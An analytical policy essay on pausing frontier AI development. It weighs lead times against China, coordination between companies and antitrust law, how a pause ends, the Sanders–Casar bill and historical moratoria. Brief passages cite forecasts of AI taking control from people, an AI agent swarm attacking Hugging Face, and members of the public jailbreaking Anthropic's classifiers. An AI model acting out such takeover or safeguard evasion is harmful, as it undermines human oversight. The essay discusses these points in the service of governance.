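With a four-month lead, the pause works only if the followers slow down, and they are least likely to do so in the first few months. It would be safer to plan for three months and do the other two months' work beforehand, such as agreeing on the tests and hiring the testers. An eight-month lead is enough for the pause and an overrun of several weeks, but not for a second pause soon afterwards. A 12-month lead leaves plenty of room. However, the half-speed column doesn't apply if the 12 months comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate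 for a full halt, because that estimate already assumes slower followers.

The last column keeps a month in reserve because a government needs time to notice that a rival is close, and companies need time to restart their work. A month may be too little because rivals can hide their best models, as American companies do.

If the work takes longer than the lead allows, a partial limit may be better than a full stop. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, so each halving of the advantage shortens the lead by about three and a quarter months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose roughly that much of their lead once, however long the limit lasted, whereas a full stop would shorten it further every month. This simple calculation leaves out the growing role of AI in AI research, which could make the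 loss larger.

The table does not apply to a pause that covers only releases, because companies would keep improving their models internally. Their main risk would be losing customers. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue in a slowdown but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

### Would a one-country pause hand over the lead?

Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). The full argument has four premises: Chinese companies would carry on while American ones stopped, they would catch up before the pause ended, America could not regain its lead, and Chinese leadership would be worse than the dangers the pause reduces.

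Nobody knows whether China would continue developing frontier AI during an American pause. The AI Futures Project thinks China might pause too, because it also wants AI development to be safe. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei had combined that proposal with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing's reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a pause without those restrictions.

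Whether Chinese companies would catch up depends on the length of the pause. Every estimate above implies that they could not do so in six weeks, and nearly all imply that they could in two years. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the worry was overblown for three reasons: pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's supply of chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared the Communist Party. The first two reasons still have some force, but the third is much weaker now that Chinese companies are working so hard to copy American models.

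Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead, because a company that has relied on following others must then work out for itself what to do next. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi uses this point to argue that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier much further.

In reply to the third premise, the AI Futures Project argues that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent, and that they would still have far more computing power. This works only if American officials can detect China's progress and are willing to end the pause in time. The third premise is strongest if AI soon does most AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow quickly.

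The fourth premise involves a comparison that nobody can make with much confidence. The AI Futures Project supposes, for illustration, that racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of AI permanently taking control from people, and that careful pacing could cut this to about 40 per cent while America stayed ahead. Someone who accepts those numbers would risk a good part of the lead, but someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent would not. The group also argues that, regardless of these numbers, American companies cannot yet stop a hostile state from stealing their models, so China might soon have any very powerful model they raced to build. Using a pause to improve security could therefore give them a larger lead at the most dangerous stage.

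Amodei accepts much of the objection, and it is one reason he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He prefers to slow down only as much as the lead over China allows, and to lengthen that lead with chip controls, better protection against theft and limits on distillation. Thezvi complains that Amodei does not say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition is due to China, since his other reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

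Lifland takes the opposite view. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He wants the pause in order to get a deal, and does not expect the companies to solve alignment during a pause by one country, because he thinks that would take far longer than their lead would last.

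### Pausing early or late

The best argument for waiting to pause is that extra time is more useful when models are more capable, because researchers can study the behaviour they fear and use the models to help. Amodei objected to a pause on these grounds in 2023. The AI Futures Project agrees that extra time is most valuable late in the process, and a long early pause could use up the lead before then.

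The argument for pausing early is that it leaves everyone else with more work to do before they can build a dangerous system. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react if it broke the deal. If the leading AI developers pause when they are 12 months' work from a dangerous system, a rival four months behind them has 16 months to go. If they wait until they are three months away, the rival has only seven, and a thief who steals their newest model has three. The real times may be shorter, because better models speed up the remaining work.

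A late pause may also never happen. Developers could pass the danger point while officials are still arguing over whether they have reached it, or a new government could abandon the plan. In September Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. If he is right, a government that starts preparing after the warning signs appear will have little time.

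In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was confident only that strict limits should start by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts put that point between 2027 and 2030. Some of the team thought starting immediately would clearly be good, while others thought it neutral or only slightly good. They all supported an immediate moderate trial so that governments and auditors could practise. By December, Lifland was recommending a pause as soon as possible.

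### Agreements between companies

A company can pause alone for less time than a country can, because its nearest competitors are usually in the same country. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the weeks before Anthropic announced its six-week delay, according to Freedom Bunker. Companies therefore prefer conditional promises. In June Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". An agreement would make that condition easier to meet.

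Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to coordinate a pause when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Companies could publish their results and pause voluntarily under public pressure. They could sign a contract with penalties. They could hire the same auditor, who would test all their models, warn the other companies when one model failed and decide when work could resume. Or a law could require them to test and pause, with a regulator in charge.

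They consider the voluntary version the weakest and eventually want a legal requirement, but they think the shared auditor is especially promising because companies might agree to it sooner. The auditor would help decide how long a pause lasts. Companies whose models passed would want to restart before the one whose model failed, and if the companies decided by vote, they could put their business first. An independent auditor would have less reason to do so. The auditor would also make it harder for a leading company to fake an alarm to hold back its rivals.

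The main legal obstacle to a coordinated pause is antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing not to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explained in March 2026 that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A coordinated pause is a hard case because companies that agree to delay their products are restricting output, as a cartel does, even if their motive is safety. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public interest as a defence. The European Union has a similar ban on agreements that restrict competition.

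*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing antitrust exceptions offer only partial protection. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, covers some joint research. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make separate promises without discussing them, or let an auditor pass on the warnings. These measures would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because American courts can find a conspiracy among rivals who coordinate through a go-between.

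### Where the antitrust problem stands in 2026

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, opened a public inquiry into collaborations among competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, welcomed the inquiry and argued that the agencies should ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pause would temporarily do both, so its defenders would have to show that the gain in safety justified these effects.

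The argument became public in September, when Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies should not write the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Yet AI companies went on to ask Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

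Other officials thought an exemption was unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

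These assurances are of limited use to companies planning a pause. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which Woodward mentioned, covers technical information about threats, but according to Mondaq it does not necessarily settle whether companies can agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. The department can also review a planned agreement and say whether it intends to challenge one.

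Even a favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes one from 21 September alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities would need special protection.

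A pause ordered by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same order have not made an agreement with one another. American law also generally allows rivals to lobby together for such an order. An antitrust exemption might be quicker to pass than a full pause law and would let companies act without waiting for a regulator, but it would leave them to decide how long they stopped competing.

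## How a pause should end: dates, conditions and defaults

The work a pause is meant to allow time for may finish early, late or never, so drafters who have chosen a length still have to decide how the pause ends. The law can set a date, name a condition, or leave the decision to an official. It also sets a default for what happens if nobody acts. Legislatures are slow and agencies are often short of staff, so the default will sometimes determine whether the pause ends.

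### Who has to act

A pause with a fixed end date lapses on that date unless somebody extends it, so ending it requires no evidence or further decision. An exit condition, such as a passed safety test or a published set of rules, must be met before the pause can end. Somebody has to establish that it has been met, so a pause with only a condition continues if, for example, nobody runs the safety test.

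When an official decides whether to end a pause, the wording of the required finding matters more than which official makes it. A law can require the official to find that releases are safe before lifting the pause, or to find that they are still dangerous before continuing it. Even with the same test results, an official who does nothing leaves the pause in place under the first rule and lets it end under the second. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would lapse after 90 days unless the commerce secretary made a new finding of danger. By contrast, the order against Fable 5 stayed in force until Lutnick chose to withdraw it.

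| Ending | Who decides | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Drafter, in advance | None on the day | Pause lapses |
| Fixed date with a vote on renewal | Legislature | Whatever its members ask for | Pause lapses |
| Exit condition | Whoever checks the condition | Test results, audits, published rules | Pause continues |
| Finding that releases are safe | Named official | Whatever the law requires | Pause continues |
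| Finding that danger remains | Named official | Whatever the law requires | Pause lapses |

A law can combine a date and a condition, for example by ending the pause on a stated date or when developers pass a test, whichever comes first. With "whichever comes later", the pause would last at least until the stated date and could continue indefinitely if developers never passed the test.

### What a sunset clause does

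A sunset clause ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in their default, since Congress can renew one and repeal the other. The default matters because passing any law is hard. During a debate on import duties in the First U.S. Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block a repeal.

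The classic argument for sunsets is Alexander Hamilton's defence, in the *Federalist Papers*, of the US Constitution's ban on funding the army for more than two years at a time. He wrote that the limit would make Congress reconsider the need for an army and vote in public, and would give the opposition a regular chance to raise the alarm. Gersen adds that lawmakers usually know more at the second vote than at the first. He therefore favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, when the first decision is more likely to be wrong or to reflect a recent fright. A pause on AI releases would be such a case, especially if Congress passed it in the weeks after an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

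The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that sunset clauses and experimental laws both suit new technologies that lawmakers have to regulate before they understand them. Experimental laws apply for a limited time, often to only some people or places, so that lawmakers can see the results before they write a general rule. However, a release pause would make a poor experiment, because all the leading American developers would stop at once, leaving nobody to compare them with. Lawmakers would learn what testers found in the withheld models, but little about what releasing those models would have done.

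The main drawback of a sunset clause is the instability caused by lobbying and negotiation before each expiry. James Madison raised this objection when Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law should expire after 19 years. A sunset also lets opponents wait. As Gersen explains, few people will spend effort on repealing a three-year law in its second year when they can more easily block its renewal in the third. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually stop a renewal by refusing to end debate.

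Gersen's formula for the value of a law to those who benefit from it can also estimate what a pause costs a developer. Suppose the pause costs the company an amount v each month, and the company values each month's cost at 99 per cent of the previous month's. Six months then cost v + 0.99v + … + 0.99⁵v, or about 5.9v. A permanent rule with the same monthly cost would cost v ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100v, so the company has far more reason to fight it. If the company expects each six-month term to have an even chance of renewal, the pause costs it about 11v, and if the chance is nine in ten, about 38v. Developers will therefore lobby much harder against a pause they expect to be renewed than against one they expect to end after six months.

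*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* adds that renewal depends on whether key lawmakers can accept the permanent policy that would apply once the temporary one expires. Worried lawmakers will vote to renew a release pause they dislike if no rules would replace it, but many of them may let it expire if a permanent duty to test models before release would take its place. A drafter who wants the pause to end should therefore write the permanent rules first, or at least a simple version of them.

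### Whether lawmakers carry out the reviews

The broadest test of forced review took place in the American states. From 1976, about half of them passed sunset laws that would close agencies or end regulations unless lawmakers reviewed and renewed them. Gersen cites mixed evidence on how well these laws worked. A study of Tennessee found that legislators reviewed agencies more under the state's sunset law. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, found the laws disappointing because they had abolished only trivial regulations, which lawmakers would probably have repealed anyway. The reviews took a lot of work from both agencies and legislators, and the laws soon fell out of favour.

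Congress has a similarly uneven record with individual laws. It intensely debated the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When it missed the original deadline, it extended them for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006. It let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expire after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. Congress also periodically extends a package of temporary tax provisions, which suggests that renewal votes can become routine.

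Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, is much more sceptical than Gersen and argues that sunsets lack their claimed benefits and harm the political process. Kysar doubts that they give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The state experience partly supports this view, because a review can take place without anyone learning much. A pause law could reduce the problem by requiring testers to publish their results a month before the vote. Lawmakers would also be deciding a narrower question than whether a whole agency should exist.

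A pause may still affect developers after it lapses. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws also influence behaviour that does not depend on enforcement, and that this influence can outlast the law. A developer that hired testers and built safer systems during a pause might keep them, though competition would give it a reason to cut that spending.

### Finke's study of exit conditions

In 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. The paper's suggested conditions for ending the treaty include an established consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and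 a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. These conditions all call for judgement, so the signatories could argue for years over whether they had met them.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses this problem in a scenario where NATO members and China have signed an agreement setting a similar limit on training compute. The limit would rise in steps as the parties met agreed conditions. Progress would continue in the meantime because developers could still improve their data and methods.

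None of the nine earlier treaties Finke surveys includes a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

| Treaty | Duration | Countries that used the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years, then until two years after any party gave notice | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
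| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | North Korea; many members do not recognise its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | None |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) and its Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | None |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 15 years, renewable for 5 | None; later treaties replaced it |
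| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | No end date | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | None |

The naval treaty is the closest match in that it limited ships nobody had built yet. A first term can also lead to a permanent rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to meet after 25 years and decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

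Finke judges exit conditions by four criteria, listed here in order of importance in Finke's scenario. Accuracy means the condition holds only when the parties have dealt with the danger, even if companies or campaigners try to manipulate the condition. Sovereignty means countries keep enough freedom to change their minds. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition holds, and precedent means similar conditions have worked before.

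| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
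| Conditions that the parties agree later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and some are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no exit condition as low in the discussion but medium in the table. The high score for verifying an absence of incidents also looks generous, because it is often unclear whether the AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, about one a day, so a condition of no incidents at all would never hold, and a drafter would have to set a minimum severity. Even then, an absence of incidents would be weak evidence about models that nobody outside the companies could use, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

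"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to specify. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen enough, but governments might weigh unemployment or rogue AI differently from the council. The parties could instead require solutions to a list of technical problems, or a model that withstands a set amount of attack by paid testers.

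Anthropic's tests of an earlier set of classifiers show how much the details of such an attack matter. Finke reports that testers spent about 3,000 hours on the system and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When Anthropic opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days, so the system would have met a condition based on the first test but not one based on the second.

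Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept them, because an organisation acting alone might set conditions that were too strict or too lax. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke bases this on the Vienna Convention, whose members first committed to research on ozone and agreed on binding limits two years later. But Finke would apply the restrictions from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

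Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so this notice period should let the signatories stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the clause.

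The agreement is most vulnerable at the end of the fifth year. If extending it requires everyone's consent, a government that wants no limits can end it by refusing both the proposed conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that a named group of signatories could approve the move to the next phase on its own, which would reduce the power of a single holdout. The same group should be able to approve the extension.

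Only part of this design suits a release pause in one country. Five years is far longer than America's lead over China, and four months' notice would take up most of a six-month pause. But a drafter could set a first term, assign someone to propose exit conditions during it, and allow one short extension if the conditions are not ready.

### The Sanders–Casar bill and an empty department

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promised that the Sanders–Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would "immediately pause" the development of increasingly powerful AI. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the pause would last until a new federal regulatory department is "up and running" and has established clear rules and processes for reviewing models. The summary gives no deadline for this.

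News reports describe a much stricter condition. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) and The Standard report that the department would have to be fully staffed and to have written its safety rules. A department can operate for years with hundreds of vacancies, and few government departments are ever fully staffed if that means having no vacancies.

The department could remain unready if the president did not nominate a secretary, the Senate did not confirm one, or Congress did not provide enough money. In 2011, 44 senators vowed to block any director of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until Congress weakened the office, and the Senate did not confirm one until 2013. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases, so they piled up. Under the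 Sanders–Casar bill, a similar vacancy would prolong the pause.

That would give people who wanted a permanent ban a reason to obstruct the department meant to end the pause. A simple majority of senators can confirm a secretary, but a minority can usually hold up the department's budget. A president who opposed the pause would have reason to fill the posts quickly with people who shared his view and have them write weak rules. The condition would then hold, because it requires rules to exist but not to work.

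The pause would also weaken over time if the department never became ready. According to The Standard, it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the new secretary would adjust that threshold every year. Without a secretary, the threshold would stay fixed, and more efficient training would let developers build ever stronger models below it. The companies that the pause was meant to stop would still be held back while others caught up with them.

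The pause could also make existing models less safe. Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", according to Scripps News, but The Standard reports that developers could not modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause. If that applied to models already on sale, it would block security fixes for as long as the department stayed unstaffed.

Two other bills differ in who must act to end a restriction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders also introduced, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Congress would therefore have to agree twice, first to stop construction and then on the rules that would let it resume. Another U.S. Senate bill would ban the deployment of advanced AI systems unless developers comply with a federal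 evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It gives the energy secretary 90 days to set up the programme.

A deadline for the official is an improvement, but missing it needs to have a consequence. When officials missed their 2025 deadline for a gain-of-function policy, the researchers kept waiting. If Sanders reintroduces his bill in January, the sponsors could let the pause lapse if the rules are not ready after, say, nine months. They could also replace "fully staffed" with a minimum number of qualified reviewers, and name an existing official to run the review until the Senate confirms a secretary. The law that created the consumer bureau similarly gave the Treasury secretary some of the bureau's powers in the interim.

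### With a date or without one

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems, with no set end date, until developers can guarantee their safety. The argument for this position is that nobody knows how long safety research will take, so any date chosen in advance is a guess. If the date comes too early, developers may go ahead with systems they still cannot control. A known date also weakens the incentive to solve the problem, because a company can wait for the pause to end instead of proving that its model is safe. Finke warns that developers who are confident a limit will expire can use the time to prepare for a burst of new work.

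ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, calls it a ban on advances in AI and warns that it would delay medical breakthroughs and raise families' living costs. The bill permanently prohibits only superintelligence and certain other dangerous systems, so calling it a ban is an exaggeration if the pause ends soon, but becomes more accurate the longer the pause lasts. A pause that requires a guarantee of safety could be a ban in practice, because such a guarantee may be impossible for any complex technology.

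California's law on nuclear power shows how a conditional pause can last for decades. In 1976 the state barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. The concern was reasonable and the condition was clear, but meeting it depended on people outside the state whom the law did not bind. Half a century later, the United States still has no permanent repository for that waste.

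Lawmakers can keep renewing a pause that has an end date, as Swiss lawmakers have done with a moratorium on genetically modified crops, but each renewal requires a vote that their constituents can see. Without a date, supporters of the pause need only block a repeal to keep it in place. For a release pause in one country, a date also limits the damage if rivals catch up sooner than expected. PauseAI's argument is stronger for an international halt to training systems that could escape human control, because one early release could be irreversible and a lapse would free every developer at once.

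### One 180-day pause with four endings

Suppose that Congress halts the general release of new frontier models for 180 days from 1 March 2027, so that developers can improve their safeguards against hacking. Teams of paid outsiders will attack each model for a fixed number of hours, and the model passes if none of them gets it to produce a working attack on a set list of computer systems. Congress could choose any of four endings:

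- **Date:** the pause ends on 28 August, whatever the tests find.
- **Condition:** it ends for each model when that model passes.
- **Finding:** it ends when the commerce secretary certifies that releases are safe.
- **Combination:** it ends for each model when that model passes, and otherwise on 28 August. The secretary can extend it by 60 days, at most twice, by publishing results that show that the model failed.

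| Ending | Models pass on 1 July | Models still fail in August | Nobody runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Ends 28 August | Ends 28 August | Ends 28 August |
| Condition | Ends 1 July | Continues until they pass | Continues |
| Finding | Ends when the secretary signs | Continues, unless the secretary signs anyway | Continues |
| Combination | Ends 1 July | Ends 26 December at the latest | Ends 28 August |

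If the models pass on 1 July, a pause that ends only on the set date makes customers wait another 58 days for no benefit. The secretary could issue the certificate the same day or much later. An official has a good reason to ask for one more test if the public would blame them for a disaster but not for a delay. Developers gain from finishing early under both the condition and the combination.

If the models still fail in August, the date produces the worst result. Developers could release models that testers had just used to create working attacks, unless Congress passed a new law during a month when its members are usually away. A drafter who wants a real vote on renewal should choose a different month. The condition keeps those models off the market, but it puts great pressure on whoever runs the test to make it easier. The secretary could give in to similar pressure or trade approval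 for private promises, as may have happened with Fable 5. Under the combination, the extensions run to 27 October and then to 26 December, after which even a failing model could go on sale. Congress would have four more months to write a permanent rule and a published record of failures to draw on, but it might still not act.

The endings differ most if the government never hires the testers. A pause that ends only with a test or a certificate would continue, even though no developer had failed anything. A developer could sue, because American courts can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but that would take time, and the court usually wouldn't tell the agency what to decide. A pause that ends on a date, or under the combination, would lapse on 28 August, and untested models would go on sale.

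Whether the withheld models should go on sale depends on what more time would achieve. Let p be the chance that the models are still dangerous, H the harm from releasing them if they are, C the loss from waiting another 60 days, and r the share of the harm that those 60 days would prevent. Continuing the pause is worthwhile if r × p × H is greater than C. If the chance of danger is 10 per cent and the harm would be 100 times the loss from waiting, the extra time must prevent more than a tenth of the harm. An agency with no testers would prevent almost none of it. Hospitals and power companies might still use the time to repair their software, and a drafter who expects them to has a better reason to let the pause continue by default.

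If the pause lapses when the government fails to act, developers also have a reason to obstruct testing. A company could hand its model over late, or refuse testers the access they need, and then wait for 28 August. The 180 days should therefore run separately for each developer, starting only once it has given testers a working model. If the government did nothing, a company that cooperated on the first day could release its model in August, while one that delayed until June would have to wait until December.

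## What became of moratoria in other sectors

Drafters outside AI have tried most of these endings. In 1974 a group of biologists halted some of their own experiments until a condition held. Swiss voters banned the growing of genetically modified crops until a fixed date, which parliament has since moved five times. An international commission stopped commercial whaling and promised a review, but set no end date. American regulators banned short-selling until the first of two events occurred. New York's limit on cryptocurrency mining expired on schedule, before the state had finished the study meant to inform the next decision.

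### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so an engineered strain might have spread among people. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. They asked only for careful thought about work with other animal DNA. They admitted that the danger was potential and that there was little data.

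The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". The 11 signatories set no date, but they called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone complied with the moratorium. The meeting took place on time in February 1975, at Asilomar in California. About 150 scientists attended according to the library, or 134 according to Time's *Doomsday*. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could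 not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, the NIH turned this agreement into formal rules for the researchers it funded.

The letter allowed the pause to end once the hazards had been better evaluated or once there was a way to contain the organisms, and that "or" probably shortened the pause by years. Asilomar provided a way to contain the organisms, but the hazards remained largely unevaluated. NIH scientists did not publish their main test of the hazard, which used a mouse virus, until 1979. The result was reassuring, and by then the NIH had already begun to relax its rules. If the letter had required both conditions, the experiments might have waited for that result.

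Like AI developers, these biologists were a small group who understood the technology, worried about it before anyone had been hurt, and could rely on containment instead of proof of safety, as Anthropic hopes to do with its restricted computing clusters. But the biologists were competing mainly for scientific credit. Herbert Boyer, one of the signatories, did not help found Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, until 1976. The NIH also paid for much of the research and could withdraw its grants, whereas frontier AI companies depend on sales and investment. And the halt applied to experiments, so it is a better precedent for a pause on training than for one on releases.

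### Swiss crops, from 2005

On 27 November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* gives its end date as 27 November 2010 and its legal basis as an article of the constitution. The ban has never covered field trials or the sale of modified food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

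In 2009 the government asked parliament to extend the moratorium by three years. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) explained that the extra time was for developing the science. In 2012 a national research programme reported no harm to health or the environment from the crops it had examined. Within months parliament extended the moratorium again, to the end of 2017. Further extensions took it to 2021, 2025 and 2030, by which time a moratorium planned for five years will have lasted 25.

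Parliament tried to force a decision when it extended the moratorium to 2025, the fourth extension by the count of the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act of 21 March 2003 on Non-Human Gene Technology* (2003), as amended, required the government to submit a draft law by mid-2024 that would authorise plants from new breeding techniques according to their risk. These techniques include gene editing, which hardly existed in 2005. The government missed the deadline. In September 2024 it announced that it would draft the law, and it planned to send a bill to parliament in early 2026 (Swissinfo, 2024).

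There was no penalty for missing the deadline. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that a parliamentary committee proposed an extension to the end of 2027, but the government argued for a five-year extension and got it. The lower house voted for it by 153 to 42. Swissinfo attributes the extension to slow progress on the new law, which would have left a legal vacuum when the ban expired. Each time the moratorium was due to expire, some work was still unfinished, though usually not the same work as the time before. At first it was the science, and later it was the rules for new techniques.

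The moratorium also has supporters who benefit from it. A ban keeps all Swiss crops free of genetic modification, which spares organic farmers the cost of keeping their harvests separate. *As Switzerland mulls ending its ban on crop biotechnology* (2024), from the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favours the technology, describes organic farmers and environmental groups campaigning against reform. In *Switzerland extends moratorium*, VLOG, a German trade association for food made without genetic engineering, called the extension to 2025 good news for its sector across Europe. These groups probably don't account for every renewal on their own, since a majority of 153 to 42 extends far beyond the organic sector and voters had approved the ban themselves.

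Of the five moratoria, this one is the closest in scope to a release pause, because it keeps a product from general use while research continues. Parliament also extended it to a technology that nobody had in mind at the start, as a legislature renewing an AI pause would have to do within months. The consequences of waiting are quite different, however. Switzerland can import food, and no rival gains much power over it by growing modified maize first. A country that held back AI models for 25 years would be using tools a generation behind everyone else's.

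### Commercial whaling, from 1982

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted by 25 to 7 to stop commercial whaling after a delay of about three years. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set the limits for all stocks at zero for the 1985/86 season "and thereafter", with no end date. The commission would keep the rule under review and, by 1990 at the latest, assess its effects on whale stocks and consider changing it.

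Changing the moratorium on commercial whaling takes a three-quarters majority (California Coastal Commission, *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal*, 2010). Opponents of whaling needed the same majority to pass it, but the requirement has since helped them, because just over a quarter of the votes is enough to keep the catch limits at zero.

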